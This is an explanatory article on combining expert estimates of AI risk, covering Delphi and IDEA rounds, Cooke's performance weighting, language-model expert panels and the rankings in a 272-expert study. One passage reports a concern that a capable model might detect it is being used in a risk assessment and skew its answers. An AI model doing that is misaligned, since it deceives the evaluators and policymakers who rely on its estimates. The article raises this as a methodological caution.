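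The curves are there because experts tend to report the most likely value, which for a skewed quantity can be far from the mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore calls it "statistically unsound" to combine best guesses directly across experts and factors. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the models use a curve with a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a maximum $b$, whose mean is

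$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 200, with a mean of about 48. If the number of attempts per attacker has the same distribution, multiplying the most likely values gives 400 attacks, while multiplying the means gives about 2,300.

Skew also affects the final result. In the ransomware model, which had ten factors and nine human experts, the mean total risk was above the 75th percentile of the simulated results, so a report that used the median would have looked much more reassuring.

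Small differences at each step can also multiply into a large difference in the total. The project's human experts and the five specialists simulated by a language model gave probabilities that differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated specialists' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) were 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. In practice, the two groups' estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed by more than tenfold.

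If the model takes the averages of the simulated specialists' answers as inputs, it combines the specialists before multiplying the steps, and so doesn't capture any tendency of one specialist to be pessimistic at every step.

Sampling one expert at a time preserves the correlations between steps that come from differences between experts, but not all of those that come from an expert's own uncertainty. For example, an expert may be unsure how useful AI is to attackers. If it is very useful, there will be more attackers and each will be more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not link these two factors. Suppose it is equally likely that 10 attackers each succeed with probability 10% and that 100 attackers each succeed with probability 50%. The expected number of successes is 25.5, but drawing the two factors independently gives 16.5.

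In these models, experts assess each step assuming that the previous one succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. But an attacker who has got through three hard steps is probably more skilled than one known only to have got through the third. Conditioning on the previous step alone misses this difference unless the model represents skill separately. The methodology allows for a shared cause such as skill to be included as an extra node that influences several steps.

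Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop that found the same weakness across the field. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which the report calls "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modeling every link takes a lot of work, since 5 parameters have 10 pairs and 10 parameters have 45. Each link may also need a new number that nobody knows well, which can add more uncertainty than it removes. Jackson and colleagues see this as an argument for models with fewer parameters.

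Jackson and colleagues also favor running several models with different structures and averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. This also multiplies first, since each model completes its calculation before the results are pooled. It would also address the complaint that Bates relied on a single chain, and one critic of that essay suggested something similar. Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy, but nobody can yet do this for AI catastrophes. The report adds that models with very different damage estimates may still identify the same safeguards as best, and that this agreement may matter more than the size of the estimate when choosing safeguards.

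### Medians taken column by column

Pooling the parts first can go wrong even when the parts are not steps in a chain. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, studied a panel of four AI judges, each from a different developer, that refereed a scripted exercise about a cybersecurity incident. For each player action, a judge set a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeded if a 20-sided die roll plus the modifier reached the difficulty.

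The first version of the panel took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately. On one action, the judges gave these rulings:

| Ruling | Difficulty | Modifier | Lowest roll that succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 14 | +3 | 11 | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 11 | +3 | 8 | 65% |
| Judge 3 | 17 | +9 | 8 | 65% |
| Judge 4 | 12 | +6 | 6 | 75% |
| Median of each part | 13 | +4.5 | 9 | 60% |
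| Median of the chances | | | 8 | 65% |

The judges who set the lowest and highest difficulties, 11 and 17, arrived at the same chance, because the judge who set 17 also gave the largest modifier. The range of difficulties therefore overstates how much these two disagree. Taking separate medians loses the link between each judge's difficulty and modifier, and produces a combination that no judge chose. Here, a roll of 8 would fail under the separate medians but succeed under the median of the chances.

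Across the exercise, the two rules differed on 307 of 378 rulings, by about two points of difficulty on average and by as much as seven. One point is one face of the die, or five percentage points. A different difficulty changes whether an attempt succeeds only if the roll falls between the two targets, so most of the 307 differences would not have changed the result.

The exercise had no correct answers, so Epstein could not test which aggregation rule gives better rulings. The argument for taking the median of the chances of success is that it compares the judges on the number that decides the outcome. On difficulty alone, the final panel would have looked far more lenient than the exercise's rulebook, with a mean difficulty of 5.9 against 9.3. But the panel used no modifier, and its mean chance of success was 75.4%, almost the same as the rulebook's 74.3%.

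## Delphi rounds and weighted experts

The rules covered so far take the experts' answers as given. In the Delphi method, which the 272-expert study of AI risks used, experts see the rest of the panel's answers and may revise their own before the analyst combines them. The analyst still needs a formula, since even revised answers rarely match. Performance weighting changes only how much each answer counts.

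### How the rounds work

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Scalable Delphi*. Experts read a briefing, and each privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the panel agrees, where it disagrees and the outliers' reasons. The experts then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

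The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which SaferAI uses for its risk models, is a shorter variant of Delphi with open discussion. Each expert first looks into the question alone, then gives a best estimate, a plausible range and a level of confidence in that range. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) sets that confidence level between 50% and 100%. One expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 90% sure, so the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level, such as 80%. The experts then see each other's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and anonymously give a second estimate.

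Unlike classic Delphi, IDEA does not aim for consensus. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, argue that discussion lets people sort out what a question means, while the anonymous second answer protects them from pressure to follow a dominant colleague. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that IDEA does not prescribe a formula for combining the final answers, so two teams could run identical rounds and publish different numbers.

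### What a second round adds

Research reviewed by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues suggests that Delphi can make answers more accurate over successive rounds, but answers may also converge without getting closer to the truth. Feedback seems to help mainly when it includes reasons.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, could compare first and second answers with the truth. They recruited 76 people to forecast 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as wind speed and the number of stranded turtles, and assigned them at random to eight groups. Monitoring programmes later supplied the true values. On the study's error score, lower is better:

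| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group estimate | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Most of the improvement from 0.042 to 0.027 came from pooling the first answers, which required no discussion. The second round made six of the eight groups slightly more accurate and two slightly less. It also brought the groups' 80% ranges closer to their stated confidence, as the share that contained the truth rose from 69% to 77%. A pool of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than the average group of five to nine.

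When a group's best estimate changed, it moved toward the truth only 52% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44% to 60%. The second round still helped because some corrections were very large. When estimating the density of a coral-eating starfish, two people reduced their errors by more than 20 starfish per two-minute survey, where 0.22 per survey marks the start of an outbreak. Hemming and colleagues attribute such large corrections mostly to clearing up ambiguous wording. Through discussion, experts can therefore distinguish a misreading from real knowledge, which a formula cannot do. Some of the gain might also have come from simply thinking again, since all eight groups received feedback, leaving none for comparison.

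### The pull of the group statistic

The summary experts see between rounds can change the result even if it contains no new information about the risk. Suppose three experts answer 2%, 5% and 40%, and each then moves halfway toward the figure in the summary.

| | First answers | After seeing the mean | After seeing the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2%, 5%, 40% | 8.8%, 10.3%, 27.8% | 3.5%, 5%, 22.5% |
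| Mean | 15.7% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| Median | 5.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.2% | 14.0% | 7.6% |

Showing experts the mean doubles the median and leaves the mean unchanged, while showing them the median cuts the mean by a third. Either way, the gap between the highest and lowest answers halves, which looks like growing agreement. The facilitator's choice of summary statistic therefore acts as a hidden aggregation rule, which is left out if a study's report gives only the final formula. IDEA reduces the problem by showing experts a plot of everyone's estimates and the reasons for them.

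Real experts do move toward the group. Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed the human panel from the ransomware study and found that a measure of disagreement fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. Fewer than 1% of the experts' written reasons mentioned the panel's mean. The reasons therefore may not show which experts were persuaded by an argument and which just moved toward the middle.

### Consensus thresholds and drop-out

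Some Delphi studies declare consensus once a set share of the panel agrees. Suppose ten experts rate the urgency of a risk from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. If agreement means choosing 4 or 5, seven of the ten agree, which is consensus under a 70% threshold but not under a 75% one. If only a 5 counts as agreement, the share falls to 20%.

If two of the three low raters leave before the next round, seven of the remaining eight, or 88%, will have chosen 4 or 5. The panel then passes even an 80% threshold, although nobody has changed an answer. If all ten stay and one low rater switches to 4, the share rises to 80%, whether a good argument or fatigue caused the switch.

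A consensus threshold in percentage points is especially misleading for rare risks. Answers of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 5% would count as consensus under a rule that allows a five-point spread, even though the highest is 500 times the lowest. Answers of 40% and 50% would not, although their odds differ only by a factor of 1.5.

Losing participants did little harm to accuracy in the reef study. Eighteen people left after the first round, mostly because they were too busy, and their first answers had been about as accurate as everyone else's. Carrying those answers into the final pool made the groups' estimates slightly less accurate, since the people who left had missed the discussion. But if people leave because they are tired of being outvoted, removing their answers makes the panel appear to agree more than it did. An analyst can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those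 who left with those of the people who stayed. Publishing all the first-round answers would let readers check too.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known way to weight experts unequally. The experts answer test questions from their own field, whose answers they do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

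The calibration score measures how well these statements fit the true answers. If an expert is well calibrated, the four intervals (below the range, its lower part, its upper part, above it) should catch the truth in 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of cases. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the observed shares $s_i$. With $N$ test questions, the score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

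$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \;\ge\; 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard measure of how far counts stray from their expected values by chance. Two invented experts show how harsh the score is after ten questions:

| | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
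| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

The information score is higher for narrower ranges, and an expert's weight is proportional to the product of this score and the calibration score. If B's much narrower ranges give B an information score of 2 and A scores 1, the products are 0.028 for B and 0.68 for A, so B still gets only 4% of the weight. The usual version of the model also gives no weight to experts below a calibration cut-off, which is chosen to give the best-scoring combination. Overconfidence like B's is common. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report that about three quarters of 530 experts would fail a calibration test at the 5% level.

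The weights then go into a linear pool. With equal weights, the answers 2%, 5% and 40% give 15.7%. If the three experts earn weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is

$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 6.7\%$$

If three experts estimate a risk at 2%, 5% and 40% and receive weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7%. The expert who said 40% contributes 4 of those 6.7 percentage points, even with a weight of 0.1. Reversing the order of the weights raises the mean to 25.7%. A geometric mean of odds with the original weights gives 3.7%, so the analyst has to choose a pooling rule as well as the weights.

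### How the weights do on new questions

Weights nearly always look good on the questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and the weighted pool beat the equal-weight pool on those questions in 32 of them. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the test questions and scores the pool on the others. An early attempt found the weighted pool ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and found it ahead in 26 of 33. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies and found it ahead in 42.

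The combined score in these comparisons multiplies calibration by information. On new questions, the weighted pools were less well calibrated than the equal-weight pools (0.43 against 0.54), but they had higher combined scores because their ranges were narrower. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is modest. But a regulator worried about the worst plausible case may prefer the wider ranges of the equal-weight pools.

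For a single best estimate, pooling the experts' full distributions matters more than weighting the experts. The US Centers for Disease Control asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. When Cooke and colleagues pooled the full distributions, the median of the pool was close to 200 with or without performance weights.

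Across 570 such predictions, the averaged medians typically had 1.65 times the error of the weighted pools and 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight pools. Cooke and colleagues call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means the weighted pools' error was about 39% smaller. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 attributes a factor of only 1.13 to the weights themselves, and this comparison apparently tests the weights on the same questions used to set them.

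Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report that opponents of performance weighting argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences in performance were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. So experts do differ in skill, though finding the right weights for a particular panel is harder. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

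The cut-off seems to cause much of the problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 test questions and scored them on 40 new ones. With an optimised cut-off, the model put almost all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing over equal weights. Without the optimised cut-off, the error score was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. An analyst who has good test questions should probably keep the weights and drop the optimised cut-off.

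### Test questions for AI risk

Nearly all of this evidence concerns quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples. AI risk surveys mostly ask for event probabilities, and Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that measuring skill at those takes far more test questions. Suppose one expert gives 1% to every event on a list, another gives 10%, and none of the events happens. The list needs 29 events before that outcome would be less than 5% likely if the second expert were right. Ruling out 1% in favour of 0.1% by the same standard takes 299 events.

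The events must also come from the right field. There are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, and Jackson and colleagues add that records of near misses are poor. Questions about next year's benchmark scores are easy to write, but they test knowledge of AI progress. In the extinction tournament, short-run accuracy was unrelated to how worried participants were about the long run.

Cooke and colleagues advise describing the ideal experiment that would settle a question, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. This is more likely to work for narrower risk models. For a model of cyberattacks, such measurements could include trials of how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

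In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so it doesn't support weighting experts by seniority when there are no test questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues tried weighting experts by other measures, including quiz scores, the number of reasons an expert gave and the width of the expert's range. Most of their 21 methods beat the plain mean and the median, but only slightly. On forecasts of whether 25 published findings would replicate, all the methods had Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.15. An extremized average did best overall, and it requires no information about individual experts. It worked because the plain average was already on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. Nobody can check whether this holds for forecasts of AI catastrophes.

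### Panels of language models

Because Delphi is expensive and slow, Lorenz and Fritz gave every role to a language model. As in SaferAI's simulated panels, a model plays five experts with different backgrounds. Another copy acts as mediator, summarising their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz aggregate the final answers using the mean for single values, the median for skewed quantities, and an equal-weight pool when each expert gives a whole distribution.

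The choice of aggregation rule affects how closely the panel's estimates appear to match those of human experts. For the number of ransomware groups that would be active with the most capable AI system, the second-round median was 27 in a panel run on GPT-5.1 and 30 among human experts. The first-round means were 27 and 52. Experts revising their answers between rounds may explain some of the difference between the two comparisons, but the human mean was also more sensitive than the median to a few high answers.

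To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other results would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The panels lost most of this accuracy when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks.

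These are good results for a pooled estimate, but they provide little evidence about Delphi, because the benchmark tests used a single round and a plain mean. The tests also involved filling gaps in a table of known scores, which is much easier than judging an attack that has never happened.

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts with panels of AI models. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates of the chance that AI help would let someone develop working malware differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The model panels agreed less with the human experts on questions where the experts were themselves unsure. The Claude panel expected 175 ransomware groups, while the humans expected 30. Both model panels estimated about half as much sea level rise from melting ice by 2050, under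 high warming, as the humans did.

The ransomware study also produced a clear case of conformity. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay average $550,000. The question was meant to ask for the average among those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. In the Claude panel, the one expert with the intended reading answered $575,000, saw a summary with a mean of $254,000, and dropped to $275,000 on the grounds that its first answer was an outlier. The second round therefore increased agreement in the panel but moved it further from the right answer. The equivalent expert in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and explained how the others might have misread the question. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every expert's first estimate for the least capable AI system was within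 6% of $550,000.

Simulated experts' estimates also vary less between personas than between models. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round and 0.5 after mediation, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than a panel, and the small spread in their final answers is a poor measure of uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round spread and disagreement between models instead.

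Jackson and colleagues worry that using AI systems to estimate AI risk is circular, because the systems making the estimates are built in the same way as those posing the risk. The estimates reflect the systems' training data, and a more capable model might detect that it is being used in a risk assessment and skew its answers. Policymakers may also trust a panel of AI systems less than a human one, even if it is equally accurate.

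Performance weights are easier to apply to models than to people, because models can answer hundreds of test questions without tiring. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to a panel of language models and found that the weights helped most when some models were unreliable, particularly when a model failed only in certain subjects. When all the models were strong, equal averaging was competitive. The weights still depend on questions with known answers in the relevant subject, and few such questions exist for AI catastrophes.

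## Ranking many AI risks: average severity, worst-case probability and votes

A government or company that cannot tackle every AI risk at once has to rank them, and the ranking depends on how an analyst scores the experts' answers. The most detailed example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts that a team from MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. It ranks 24 kinds of risk, from unfair discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, by several methods, which produce different orders.

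### How the experts scored the risks

The experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the panel's answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so a different group rated each risk, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

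For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

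The study numbers the levels from 1 to 5. If $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, the expected severity of a risk is

$$S = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% across five severity levels, which has an expected severity of 2.55. The chart also plots the probability of substantial or worse harm, which is 50% in this example, while the probability of catastrophe alone is 5%.

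The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Panel | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
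| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, ranks above power centralization by mean severity but below it by probability of catastrophe.

False information drops further, from fifth by mean severity to eighth at best by probability of catastrophe, based on the figures for three other risks. The study puts catastrophe from governance failure at 14%. It also reports that mitigations would cut the figure for misaligned AI, which pursues goals that conflict with human ones, by 8 points to 9%, which implies a starting figure of about 17%. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 17% for environmental harm.

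Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mixed up the two rankings. It lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, sorted by probability of catastrophe, so it includes false information, with a probability of 12.8%, but leaves out misalignment, at about 17%.

### Why the two rankings disagree

Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of causing substantial harm and a 50% chance of causing severe harm. Its expected severity is 3.5 and its probability of catastrophe is zero. A second risk has a 20% chance of each of the five severity levels, so its expected severity is 3.0 and its probability of catastrophe is 20%. The first risk ranks higher by expected severity, but someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe would rank the second higher.

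The same thing happens in the study on a smaller scale. Excluding catastrophic outcomes, the average severity is 3.21 for false information and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. False information is in the top five because of harm that experts expect to be serious but not catastrophic.

Mean severity also depends on the number assigned to each severity level. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 makes the step from substantial to severe as large as the step from severe to catastrophic. If "catastrophic" counted as 10 instead of 5, power centralization would score 4.37 and competitive dynamics 4.32, reversing their order.

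Even a score of 10 would be low if the scores were proportional to losses. The study defines substantial harm as losses of $1 million to $100 million, severe harm as $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic harm as $100 billion to $10 trillion or more. Typical losses for the three levels might be $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion. Each percentage point of probability of catastrophe would then add $10 billion to the expected loss, ten times as much as severe harm that was certain to occur. A ranking by expected loss would therefore be nearly the same as a ranking by probability of catastrophe.

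The probability of catastrophe also has a weakness, because it ignores differences in severity between catastrophes. A loss of $100 billion counts as much as a loss of $10 trillion, and a million deaths count as much as human extinction. The researchers acknowledge that the examples within a level may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

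Competitive dynamics is hard to place on either scale because a race causes harm mostly by making other risks worse. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Its rank also depends heavily on the scenario. With mitigations, its probability of catastrophe falls from 16.6% to 7%, below misalignment at 9% and environmental harm at 12%.

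### How firm the ranks are

Small differences in rank mean little here. Power centralization and competitive dynamics differ by 1.4 points in probability of catastrophe, with a standard error of about 4 points, judging from the two intervals. If we treat the two panels as independent, which is only roughly true, a repeat of the study with similar experts would reverse the order of these two risks more than a third of the time. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is more than two and a half standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

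The intervals don't account for differences between the panels. Suppose one expert rates only risk X, at 40%. A second rates X at 10% and Y at 20%, and a third rates only Y, at 5%. The mean is 25% for X and 12.5% for Y, although the only expert who rated both thinks Y is twice as likely. The researchers note that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. If this tendency is stronger in some fields than in others, it could change the ranking. One could check by comparing each pair of risks using only the experts who rated both.

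### Testing the "18 of 24" headline

The study's most quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The 10% is a cut-off that the researchers chose, and a note in the paper calls it "a descriptive reference level", not an objective threshold. Other cut-offs give very different headlines:

| Cut-off | Risks at or above it |
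|---|---|
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 15% | at least 6 |
| 20% | 2 |

The cut-off has some support from outside the study. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper cites guidelines for dams. But a regulator who applies such a limit needs to know whether the 10% is a good estimate, and the paper describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The definition of catastrophe also matters. The researchers raised its financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

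The headline also rests on means, which a minority of very worried experts can pull up. The published intervals suggest that this happened. For power centralization, the interval of 12.1% to 24.8% implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points across individual answers, if all 80 panelists answered. The mean was only 18%, and nobody can answer below 0%, so some answers must have been far above the mean. For example, if five-sixths of the panel had said 5% and one-sixth had said 83%, the mean and standard deviation would roughly match these figures, but the median would be 5%.

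The paper gives no medians for the probability of catastrophe, and no published reanalysis seems to calculate them, although the data are public. In the surveys of AI researchers on extinction, the mean was two to three times the median. If the mean were twice the median for every risk here, only "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" would have a median of at least 10%, and the headline count would be 2 of 24.

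The mean may still be the right choice, since the worried minority may be right. But readers could easily take "experts judged" to mean that most of the experts put each of the 18 risks above 10%, which a mean cannot show.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) contains a similar mistake. Its headline says that "one in five" scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the 21.5% is an average probability, not a share of scientists. The average would also be 21.5% if every expert had given that answer, and then all of them would think a catastrophe possible.

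MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the 18 probabilities, since the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that calculation does not hold for overlapping risks.

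The figures have drawn little public criticism. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* presented the study on an online forum, only Vasco Grilo replied. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI, and suggested that if they would hardly change, experts might be associating AI with dangers that would exist anyway. That could affect the ranking as well as the totals. For example, if environmental catastrophe had a 15% chance without AI and a 17% chance with it, AI would add only two percentage points.

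### What the top-three votes add

The experts also chose up to three risks they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality with 21.6% each. "Loss of consensus reality" means personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world.

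The paper attributes these votes to all 272 experts, but no whole number of votes out of 272 gives 21.6%, because 58 votes would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%. All the percentages fit if 213 people voted, which is about how many finished all three rounds. The five risks would then have 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 votes, so only four votes would separate second place from fifth.

Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked 8th by votes but 20th by severity. The voting rule may explain part of this gap, but the respondents also differed. Severity ratings came from self-declared specialists, whereas everyone could vote on every risk, so many people who voted for overreliance may not have rated its severity. The questions differed too, and a person can be concerned about a harm because it is widespread, even if it is unlikely to be catastrophic. Measuring the effect of the rule would require comparing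 votes and severity ratings from the same people.

Votes also depend on how finely the list divides the risks. If the list had merged disinformation and loss of consensus reality, which are closely related, the combined risk would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people chose both. It would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless at least 36 people had chosen both. Merging two risks doesn't have to change the severity ratings of the others, but it can change their rank in a vote, because people who chose both would have a choice left for another risk.

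When respondents can name only one top concern, a risk that worries many of them somewhat may get very few votes. Ananya Karanam of University College London describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about advanced AI threatening human existence, and it was not among the top ten concerns. The other 97% may still have considered the danger significant. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. The two surveys had different respondents, but a single group could give both results.

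In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues instead ranked scenarios by the share of participants who said each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, rather than "a little" or none. The spread of false information came first with 86%, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and worsening inequality (71%).

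Adding the two answers together gives "substantial" the same weight as "extreme". Engineered weapons lead inequality by only two points on this measure, 73 to 71, so either could rank first on "extreme" answers alone. If 40 of the points for weapons and 25 of those for inequality were "extreme", weapons would lead by 15 points, and swapping those shares would put inequality ahead by 15. The combined share shows which concerns are most widespread. Ranking by "extreme" answers is better for finding the gravest concerns, though it still measures worry rather than probability.

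### Averages, top choices and points by rank

All these methods are voting rules. Averaging lets each expert score every risk. A top-three vote gives one point to each of an expert's three chosen risks and none to the rest. The Borda count, which SaferAI used to merge its rankings of benchmark tasks, gives each risk points based on its position in an expert's ranking. With four risks, an expert's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0.

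Suppose five experts estimate the probability of catastrophe from four risks. To keep the example small, each expert's top two risks get a vote.

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 3% | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Expert 4 | 60% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Expert 5 | 40% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| **Mean** | **21.2%** | 5.2% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
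| **Top-two votes** | 2 | **4** | 3 | 1 |
| **Borda points** | 8 | 8 | **11** | 3 |

A different risk comes first under each rule. A has the highest mean because two experts consider it very likely. B wins the vote because four experts put it in their top two, though none puts it first. C wins the Borda count because three experts rank it first and nobody ranks it last. Neither the Borda count nor the vote reflects how far apart an expert's estimates are, so Expert 4's 60% for A counts no more than Expert 1's 10% for C.

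Adding a third risk can also reverse the order of two others under the Borda count. Suppose three of five experts rank X above Y, and the other two rank Y above X. With one point for first place and none for second, X wins by 3 to 2. If the experts also rank a third risk, Z, the first three might order them X, Y, Z and the other two Y, Z, X. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, Y has 7, X has 6 and Z has 2. Y now leads, although no expert has changed their mind about X and Y.

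Comparing risks two at a time by majority vote doesn't always avoid this, because it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three experts rank the risks X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they can't be turned into a ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can escape all such problems. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet these three conditions together:

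- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the second condition, as risk Z showed. Majority voting on pairs meets all three but doesn't always produce a ranking.

Arrow's theorem implies that each rule must fail for some set of rankings, but not necessarily for the panel at hand. It does not imply that experts' rankings are meaningless or that every rule is equally good. If one risk beats every other in majority comparisons, the panel has a clear favorite in that sense. In the five-expert example, C beats A by 3 to 2 and beats both B and D by 4 to 1.

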